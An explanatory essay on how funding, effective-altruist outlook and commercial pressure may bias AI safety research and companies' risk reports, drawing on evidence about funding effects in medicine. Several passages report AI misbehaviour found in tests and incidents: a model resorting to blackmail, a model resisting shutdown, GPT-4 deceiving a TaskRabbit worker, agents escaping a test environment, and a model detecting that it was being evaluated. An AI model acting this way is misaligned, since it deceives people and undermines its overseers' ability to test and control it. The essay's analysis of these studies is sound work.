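# How funding and outlook influence AI safety research and AI companies' risk reports

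## What critics and defenders claim

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially misuse, loss of human control and catastrophe. Much of it consists of experiments that test whether a model will help a user build a weapon, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether they could still shut it down. Other researchers write forecasts and policy proposals. A few philanthropists and the AI companies pay for a large part of this work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder, and the companies employ their own safety teams.

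Many people in the field also share a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund what does the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Malaria and farm-animal welfare were early causes. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that AI safety became a major cause later, particularly among longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. They reason that human extinction would also cost the lives of future people, who could far outnumber those alive today, so even a small reduction in its probability could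 be worth a great deal. Not all effective altruists accept this. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) that global health still gets much more of the movement's money than AI does.

AI companies report on the dangers of their models in two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically, covers more than one release, and argues for a conclusion about how much danger the company's models pose. Both are based on threat models, which are specific ways harm could occur, such as a novice getting help to grow a pathogen or a model copying itself out of the company's computers. Staff decide which threat models to test, which results to disclose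 and what to emphasise in the summary. These decisions require judgement, and the people who make them are usually paid by the company that wants to sell the model.

Critics and defenders disagree about how funding and outlook affect judgements of how dangerous AI is. Outlook here means the beliefs and values a researcher brings to the work, such as how likely they think catastrophe is and whose interests they think count. Some critics think the danger is overstated, others think it is understated, and still others think researchers are studying the wrong dangers. Defenders reply that the concern is sincere and predates the funding.

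### Exaggeration

Critics suggest several ways AI companies could benefit from warning about the dangers of AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sets out three of these theories fairly, though he rejects them all. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that companies want talk of extinction to draw attention away from plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few large, well-connected firms can satisfy. Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of seeking regulatory capture through years of effort to stir up fear and bend the industry's rules in its favor.

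A subtler version of the argument concerns grants. Kevin Bass (2026), in a post on X, alleges that one foundation with a large holding of Anthropic shares funds much of the safety field, directly or through intermediaries. Bass says the recipients include METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and a centre that supports journalism about AI risk. On this account, when the shares rise, there is more money for warnings and for the testers whom the warnings make necessary. Warnings could increase without anyone lying, which makes this a better argument than the ones about advertising. But Bass also holds that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic's growth, which would push its verdicts towards leniency. The same funding is therefore supposed to produce stronger warnings from some recipients and softer assessments from others, so a reader cannot tell from the funding which to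 expect in a given report.

In September 2026 the White House took up the charge that AI risks are exaggerated. Early that month the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the labs were gambling with people's lives, and several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September President Trump replied that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) adds that Sacks thought Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A week later Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by a political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House (*Trump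 allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The adviser accuses effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "future hypothetical people over the living". Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label, and its president, Daniela Amodei, has said "I don't identify with that terminology".

Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. The question is reasonable, and it poses a problem for the regulatory capture argument, which depends on the rules hurting other companies instead. The critics have interests too. According to Forlini, the administration worries about losing ground to China and about a stock market that AI shares have lifted, and it attacks effective altruism partly to discredit a much wider public anxiety before that anxiety leads to legislation.

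The student newspaper the Stanford Review offered a more detailed case in Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). It starts in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. An open letter followed a week later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down. Wang connects the two nonprofits that helped with the letter to effective altruism through past jobs, forum accounts, donations and funders, and concludes that the movement had premeditated the whole campaign. Readers can check these connections, but the evidence of premeditation is thin, because people who had honestly expected such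 an incident for ten years would also have produced a letter quickly.

### Understatement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers say Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause development even if rivals did not, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

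The signatories are an unusual mix, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI critic Gary Marcus, several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal, campaigners for a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the number of signatories above 1,000. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His charge is motivated reasoning rather than fraud. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

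The signatories complain about conduct and branding, and do not dispute any particular figure in a system card. Their complaint bears on the reports because of competition, since a company that must ship models and raise money has a reason to find each model safe enough. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an earlier issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace becomes a reason to loosen them again. Coxon's complaint fits this pattern. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the resignation, Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful.

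People inside the safety community make similar criticisms. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei for expecting very powerful AI within a year or two yet asking legislators to begin with transparency rules. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that the movement resists the AI companies too little because it is close to them, a closeness that the Stanford Review treats as a source of alarm.

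Anthropic had answered Coxon's version of the charge in September. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "always been transparent" about unprecedented risks, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. The company does publish frightening statements about AI, which partly supports the reply. The reply is less relevant to whether the assessments of Anthropic's own models are severe enough.

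### Neglect of present harms

Other critics object to the dangers that AI safety research focuses on. The best-known version of this objection is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to surpass human biology), extropianism and cosmism (older movements that anticipate boundless growth and a future in space), singularitarianism (the belief that machine intelligence will soon outrun ours), rationalism (here, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in people and ideas, descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, and took their notion of intelligence from it. They also see a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse in the movements, whose believers think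 a technology that could remake existence could also end it, and are driven by that fear to build it first.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva takes up this critique and proposes a mechanism. AI companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that the tests influence which research can get funded and published. Racial discrimination is treated as a matter of ethics or bias, a separate field in which no threshold obliges a company to act. Silva set out to test this argument against 69,290 conference papers and stated beforehand which results would count against it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic alone. Khlaaf says that since its first safety policy,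 the company has focused too much on future catastrophe and too little on the ordinary errors of chatbots.

The mechanism is the stronger part of the critics' case. Whether the tests leave out discrimination doesn't depend on whether the critics are right about the descent from eugenics. The usual reply, which Silva quotes from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that other problems no longer matter once everyone is extinct. That settles priorities only if extinction is reasonably likely, so the dispute depends mainly on how likely it is. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who believes that doesn't need longtermism to worry about extinction, since the victims would be people alive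 now. The critics therefore have to contest the forecasts as well as the moral philosophy.

These alliances do not follow party lines. The White House memo and Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) attack the same movement from opposite political directions. Torres also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

### Sincere concern that came first

Defenders say the critics have the order of events backwards. Alexander calls the corporate-plot stories "clearly false" because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the executives now giving the warnings did so before they had companies, and the plots would be stupid. On this view, people became afraid, then persuaded donors, and then took jobs where they thought they could help. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes part of that process from the inside.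 Open Philanthropy set up a team to investigate and document the beliefs behind its priorities, and an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Those beliefs guided its grants, though a sceptic could point out that Open Philanthropy was also paying for the investigation of them.

Even hostile observers often concede that people who warn about AI risk are sincere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but still believes that an organised network staged the publicity around the resignation. Both can be true. Sincere warnings are not a cynical sales trick, but the field can still be skewed by selection effects, which arise from who or what gets chosen rather than from anyone changing their view. A donor who funds only worried people will get a worried field,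 even if everyone in it is honest. Sincerity also doesn't answer critics who say that companies understate the risks. These critics mostly accept that Anthropic's staff are afraid, and object that they build the technology anyway.

### What each claim predicts

To make the claims easier to test, the table lists what a reader should find in the documents if each one is true.

| Claim | Choice of tests | Disclosures | Emphasis |
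|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Contrived scenarios in which models are likely to misbehave | Alarming results in full, reassuring ones missing | Catastrophe first, caveats at the back |
| Understatement | Tests that are easy to pass, or that stop before a result could delay release | Damaging results late, vague or missing | Safeguards and low overall risk |
| Neglect of present harms | Weapons, hacking and loss of control; little on discrimination or everyday error | Few results on harm to particular groups | Future danger to humanity as a whole |
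| Sincere prior concern | The dangers that researchers named before the money came, whoever pays | Results of both kinds, including ones that cost the company or funder something | The same level of worry as among experts with no stake |

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating risk, and others accuse them of understating it. A system card's estimate of a model's risk cannot be both too high and too low, so the same estimate cannot confirm both charges. But critics on each side read selectively, and both find support in the same document. Those who suspect hype cite the test in which a model resorted to blackmail, while those who suspect a cover-up cite the sentence that calls the overall risk low.

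The two claims could both be true if a company overstates the danger of AI in general, to win attention or favourable rules, while understating the danger of the model it is about to sell. *The MisAnthropic Statement* comes close to this view when it accuses Anthropic of both weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Critics who take this view need to make a more specific prediction than usual, which is that the company's essays and testimony about AI in general would overstate the danger relative to the evidence, while risk reports on its own products would understate it.

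### Ties, influence and truth

Much of the argument also treats three separate questions as one: whether a researcher has a tie to somebody with an interest in the result, whether the tie changed the work, and whether the conclusion is false. A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgement, whether or not it does, so showing that one exists answers only the first question. Wang's investigation is almost entirely about who once worked for whom. It doesn't show that the signatories would have written a different letter without those ties, and it gives no reason to doubt that the agents got out of their test environment.

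Whether a researcher has a financial tie, whether the tie influenced the work, and whether the work is correct are separate questions. A researcher whose whole salary comes from a donor worried about AI may report exactly what an unpaid one would have reported. Funding may influence a team to study biological weapons instead of discrimination, yet everything the team publishes about biological weapons may be correct. An academic with no ties can also be wrong. Grant databases and employment histories can show whether a tie exists, but finding out whether it mattered requires comparing work by people with and without the tie, or the same people's work before and after it began. Judging whether AI systems are as dangerous as a report claims requires evidence about the systems, not the report's sponsors.

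## Theory: how money and outlook could change research without dishonesty

A safety study requires many judgment calls. These include whom to hire, which question to study, how to build the test, how hard to push the model and which score should count as alarming. The team then decides how to interpret the results, what to publish and how to write the summary. Money and outlook can influence each of these decisions even when everyone reports their data truthfully. Most of the theory about how this happens comes from other fields, chiefly medicine, toxicology and social psychology.

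### Hiring and funding

A funder can shift a field without changing any researcher's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how with a case from cardiology. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress it. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged a drug by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the arrhythmia went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

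Companies that made drugs to suppress arrhythmia funded two researchers, Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth held the same views before the companies approached him as he did afterwards. The companies convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Winkle later identified a potentially deadly side effect, and the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. Suppressing arrhythmia gradually became the default test of whether such drugs worked, even among researchers with no industry funding. Then in 1989 a randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the odds of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

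To check that money could change research without corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 honest researchers who repeatedly choose between two treatments, which work 50 percent and 45 percent of the time. Each researcher uses the treatment that looks better so far, then updates on their own and colleagues' results by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, and a method can make a treatment look better or worse than it really is. A company then funds anyone whose method favors the worse treatment by more than a set margin. The money pays for extra trials, which give that researcher more influence over colleagues. Newcomers also become more likely to adopt that researcher's method, because they copy existing members in proportion to their output.

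Even small amounts of company money made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment. A funding effect, a statistical link between who pays for a study and what it concludes, could therefore appear in the data even if no researcher had been corrupted. When Holman and Bruner added an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers, the outcome got worse, because the agency mostly rewarded people whom the company had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when it judged applicants. The company had no such power when everyone in the community used the same method.

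The simulation has a known right answer, and the company in it knows exactly how each researcher's method is biased. No real funder knows that much, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether it has worked in AI safety. It also doesn't predict a single direction of bias in that field, where a philanthropist who fears catastrophe might favour methods that tend to find danger, and an AI company might favour methods that tend to find its models safe enough.

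Selection can shift the average belief in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose equal groups of researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, for a mean of 17.2 percent. If a donor funds only those at 10 percent or more, the mean among funded researchers is 26.7 percent. If a company hires only those at 20 percent or less, the mean among its staff is 9 percent. The training effect would add to this over time. If the donor's researchers published twice as much as the others, and newcomers picked up views in proportion to output, the newcomers' mean would be about 20.8 percent.

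None of these averages establishes how likely a catastrophe is. The donor may have picked the people who had studied the question longest, in which case 26.7 percent might be the best estimate. But someone who hears that "the field" puts the risk at 27 percent should know that the entry rule added more than nine points. Real donors rarely ask applicants for a number, but people who think the risk is 1 percent seldom apply, so similar selection happens anyway.

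### Choosing the question

Critics often blame longtermism for the attention that AI safety researchers give to extinction. Another invented example shows when they would be right. Harm A has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. Harm B would kill all 8 billion people alive if it happened, so its expected toll is 8 billion multiplied by its probability. If we count only people alive now, B ranks higher when its probability exceeds 1 in 8 million. A longtermist might add a trillion future lives that extinction would prevent, which lowers the threshold to about 1 in a billion. Longtermism therefore changes the ranking only if B's probability is between those two thresholds.

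| Probability of harm B | Expected toll, people alive now | Expected toll with a trillion future lives | Which harm ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | about 100 | A on both counts |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | about 10,000 | A without future lives, B with them |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 1 million | B on both counts |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 10 billion | B on both counts |

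Longtermism changes this ranking only when the probability lies between about 1 in a billion and 1 in 8 million. Even the least worried researchers in the hiring example put the probability at 1 percent, which is 80,000 times the top of that range, so ignoring future generations would not change their ranking.

The example leaves out several factors, most importantly cost and tractability (how much a given effort would reduce the harm). Suppose a grant could halve harm A and so save 500 lives. The same grant, spent on harm B, would have to cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 16 million to save as many people alive today. If the trillion future lives are counted too, a cut of about 1 in 2 billion would be enough. So longtermism can still determine where a grant goes when a danger is large but very hard to reduce, even if the donor puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent.

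The example also leaves out how many people already work on each harm. It counts only deaths, so it excludes discrimination. And it presents both death tolls as equally reliable, although one might come from hospital records and the other from a guess.

### Building the test and pushing the model

After a team chooses its question, its members' fears can affect how they design the test. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Several teams believed they had succeeded, but the psychologist Herb Terrace then reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted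 the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that most AI safety researchers are genuinely concerned about powerful AI, but think this concern may lead them to over-interpret signs that a model has gone rogue. They also note that most papers on AI scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a close community that expects human-level AI soon. Their examples are more about how experiments were designed than about researchers' attitudes. In one well-known experiment, a model discovered an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. The researchers acknowledged in supplementary material that their scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure.

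Other experiments lack a control. For example, a model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down sometimes continues the task. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses about dessert are just as inconsistent, the shutdown result is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

A contrived scenario can still be good science. It can show that a behaviour is possible, and some of the researchers say that was all they wanted to show. But it is misleading to quote the result as an estimate of how often models blackmail people.

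How hard testers push can distort results in either direction. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen shows only the minimum the model can do, because better prompts, better tools or another week of trying might have got more out of it. Testers who would be relieved by a low score can stop early and truthfully report what they saw, while those who hope for a striking result can keep going until they get one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines developers' structured arguments that their systems are safe, raises the concern, among others, that evaluators may bias tasks under pressure.

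An experiment on immigration research shows how much such choices can change results. The organisers gave 71 teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that teams in favour of immigration got more positive results than teams opposed to it, and that five design choices account for about two-thirds of the gap.

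That would be close to a direct observation of outlook influencing results, but it may not hold up. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the pattern. With the error fixed, the link to ideology is no longer statistically significant. The experiment still shows that competent teams with identical data can reach opposite conclusions, but it leaves uncertain whether their politics influenced those conclusions.

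### Setting the alarm threshold

Someone also has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. The overview *Inductive Risk* explains that more evidence reduces uncertainty but doesn't establish when the uncertainty is small enough. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel was concerned with that final decision, but Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers run the same risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret them.

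Douglas's main example is a study of rats that toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists read the same liver slides three times, for the original study in 1978, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts on the 1990 panel couldn't agree and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to lax regulation and harm the public, while one who calls them all cancerous will raise false alarms, which may impose needless costs on industry. Choosing which mistake to risk depends partly on how bad each would be, which is a question of values. Some philosophers would leave that choice to the officials who use the research. Douglas replies that the officials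 never see most of these decisions, because scientists have already made them while examining the slides.

A release decision for an AI model works in the same way. Suppose two people agree that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If one thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, that person should favor delay whenever the chance exceeds 1 percent, and so would delay this model. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and would release it, because delay is then better only above 50 percent. Both can be honest and agree on all the evidence, so an evaluator who sets a low threshold out of fear of extinction has not necessarily distorted the findings.

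Douglas limits what values may do, since wanting something to be true is no argument that it is true. In the release example, values can move the threshold from 50 percent to 1 percent, but they can't change the estimated 10 percent chance that the model schemes. This helps resolve an apparent conflict between Douglas and Summerfield and colleagues, who reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower bar of evidence for claims about scheming. High stakes can be a good reason to act on a 10 percent chance without being a reason to announce that the model schemes.

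Inductive risk also doesn't justify every threshold a company might choose. The company bears much of the cost of a delay, but most of the harm from wrongly releasing a model would fall on other people. If the company weighs the two mistakes only by what it loses from each, it will set the threshold for evidence of danger higher than is good for everyone else.

### Reading a mixed result

Test results are often mixed, and psychology helps more than philosophy in explaining how people interpret them. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two goals people may have when they reason, which are to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, or to reach a particular one. People with the second goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, rather than simply believing what they like. They feel objective throughout and don't notice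 that they would have searched for different facts and rules if they had wanted a different conclusion.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risks as mild. In an experiment by other psychologists, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides faulted the methods of the study they disagreed with, on respectable grounds such as sample size and missing controls, and they ended up further apart.

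People draw the conclusion they want only if they can make a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give in when the opposing evidence is strong enough. Readers with a motive to reject a study still recognised its strengths, though they rated them a little lower than other readers did. Motivated reasoning should therefore affect research most when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have to use judgement, and have little effect when a test gives a clear result.

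Companies increasingly have to rely on that kind of judgement. According to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 people to decide whether one of its models had crossed a threshold for autonomy, because the formal tests no longer gave clear answers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone". The 16 may well have judged correctly, but their employer wanted to release the model and they could have defended either answer. Kunda's theory predicts the most bias under those conditions.

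The format of a report can add to the problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning by design, since the developer's task is to make the strongest argument it can that the system is safe. Lawyers do the same for their clients, which works in court because another lawyer argues the other side.

Outlook can produce the same pattern without any motive. Someone who already has good grounds to think a danger is remote will reasonably suspect an error in a study that finds it. Kunda concedes that many of the older experiments can't separate such reasonable suspicion from wishful thinking, and the caffeine study was an attempt to do so. A sceptic and a worrier about AI may read the same mixed result differently simply because they started from different estimates of the danger. The law professor Dan Kahan writes in Discover's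 *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too, and that people may notice it only in those who disagree with them.

Kunda also reviews evidence that people think more carefully and show less of several common biases when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In experiments, telling people they would have to do so made no difference if they had already seen the evidence.

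### Publishing and summarising

The last decisions are about what to publish. A frightening result brings attention to an academic as well as to a company. *Sensational Science, Archaic Hominin Genetics, and Amplified Inductive Risk* describes this pressure in research on the DNA of extinct human relatives, where scientists know that a sensational topic can help their careers, which can affect how much evidence they demand before they publish. AI safety researchers may face the same pressure, since AI that deceives its makers is at least as sensational a topic.

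Short accounts of a result also tend to leave out its qualifications. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out two details that people rarely repeat: a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher also did the browsing because the model couldn't.

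The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading release documents as advertising to customers and investors. This is a fair warning about emphasis, but readers can't tell from it which way the documents will lean, because the same investor may want to hear both that a model is extremely capable and that it is under control.

A more specific argument is that companies will have stronger reasons to mislead as AI becomes more powerful. If the real danger rises, a company will have to depart further from the truth to call the risk low. Governments will also be more worried and readier to stop a project, so a company will have more to lose by admitting the risk. A delay could lose the company its lead when the lead matters most. Outsiders will find the reports harder to check too, because more of the evidence will be trade secrets and there will be less time between a report and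 the events it failed to predict.

Higher stakes could also make the reports more accurate, because rivals, governments and the public will examine them more closely, and companies may put more staff and computing power into getting them right. The argument also assumes that admitting danger hurts a company. Someone who believes that frightening claims attract investors would have to expect the reports to become more alarming as the stakes rise.

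Employees who build a dangerous system have strong reasons to want it to be safe, and could sincerely conclude from weak evidence that it is. Under Kunda's limit, they could not do this if the tests gave results too clear to explain away. But in the assessment that relied on the survey of 16 people, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not produce meaningful results because the model too often detected that it was being tested.

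## Sponsored and unsponsored studies compared

Most attempts to measure funding effects come from medicine, where many trials test similar products and most published reports name the funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method. Researchers collect the trials of a class of drug or device, group them by funder, and count how often each group's results favour the product. Hundreds of these comparisons have appeared since the mid-1990s.

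Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 studies comparing sponsored and unsponsored trials, covering more than 8,000 trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other trials were favourable on each measure, about 64 percent of sponsored trials would report that the product worked and 67 percent would reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

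The review's evidence on side effects is much weaker. Only four of the papers compared how sponsored and other trials reported harms, and the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. This limits how far the review can be applied to AI risk reports, which are mainly about harm.

### Testing the same drugs

Companies' good judgement about which drugs to test could explain part of the gap. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a company will usually pay for one only if it expects the drug to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of trials with mixed funding, but the two groups did not test the same drugs.

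Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12. Three other trials compared the same two drugs without Wyeth as sole funder, and Effexor did better in one. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. All the trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug.

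The largest funding effect in this literature is in review articles on passive smoking, where authors had more freedom than a drug trial allows. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 such reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. An article's quality, topic, year and peer review status did not predict its conclusion once Barnes and Bero had accounted for industry ties.

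Such a comparison can't show whether the money changed anybody's mind, since tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. However, *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* uses internal documents to show that in at least one case, Philip Morris executives commissioned a review and persuaded its author to weaken it. The author had originally concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but the revised version called its role "less well established".

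### How a sound study can favour its sponsor

The Cochrane reviewers found little sign of bad methods that would explain the gap. Sponsored trials were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding. Checking each trial against a standard list of flaws would therefore miss the cause.

Sponsors may influence research by choosing which questions to fund. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how law firms representing tobacco companies paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. This work drew attention away from cigarettes, even if scientists did it carefully and reported it accurately.

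A sponsor can also gain from the choice of comparison. Oostrom found that manufacturers tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. The 16 Cities Study, which R.J. Reynolds originated, compared people's exposure to tobacco smoke at work and at home. According to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that didn't. This made exposure at work look low, and the industry cited the result when it fought smoking restrictions. Barnes and colleagues argue that a proper analysis of the same data supports making workplaces smoke-free, because this would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers.

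In Oostrom's data, publication explained more of the sponsorship effect than any other factor. Observable features of the trials, such as dose, length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained about 4 percent of it, although that estimate is very imprecise. By rough calculation, the effect would shrink by about half if three more trials were missing for every unpublished one Oostrom found, and by about 90 percent if three were missing for every trial in the sample. Withholding results can strongly favour a sponsor's drug even when everything in the published paper is true. Suppose two drugs are equally good, so that each trial has an even chance of favouring either one. A company that runs four trials and publishes only the best will have a favourable result to show 15 times out of 16.

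Finally, authors can write a conclusion that goes beyond their results. In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored trials as in others. The problem may be worse where a study depends on assumptions as well as measurements. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic evaluations of statins, which lower cholesterol, and every company-sponsored evaluation concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value. An AI company's risk report is closer to one of these evaluations than to a drug trial, because it also has to combine test results with assumptions about the world.

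### What registration and disclosure achieved

Medicine's main remedy for selective reporting is registration. Before a trial begins, its investigators enter it in a public register and state which outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

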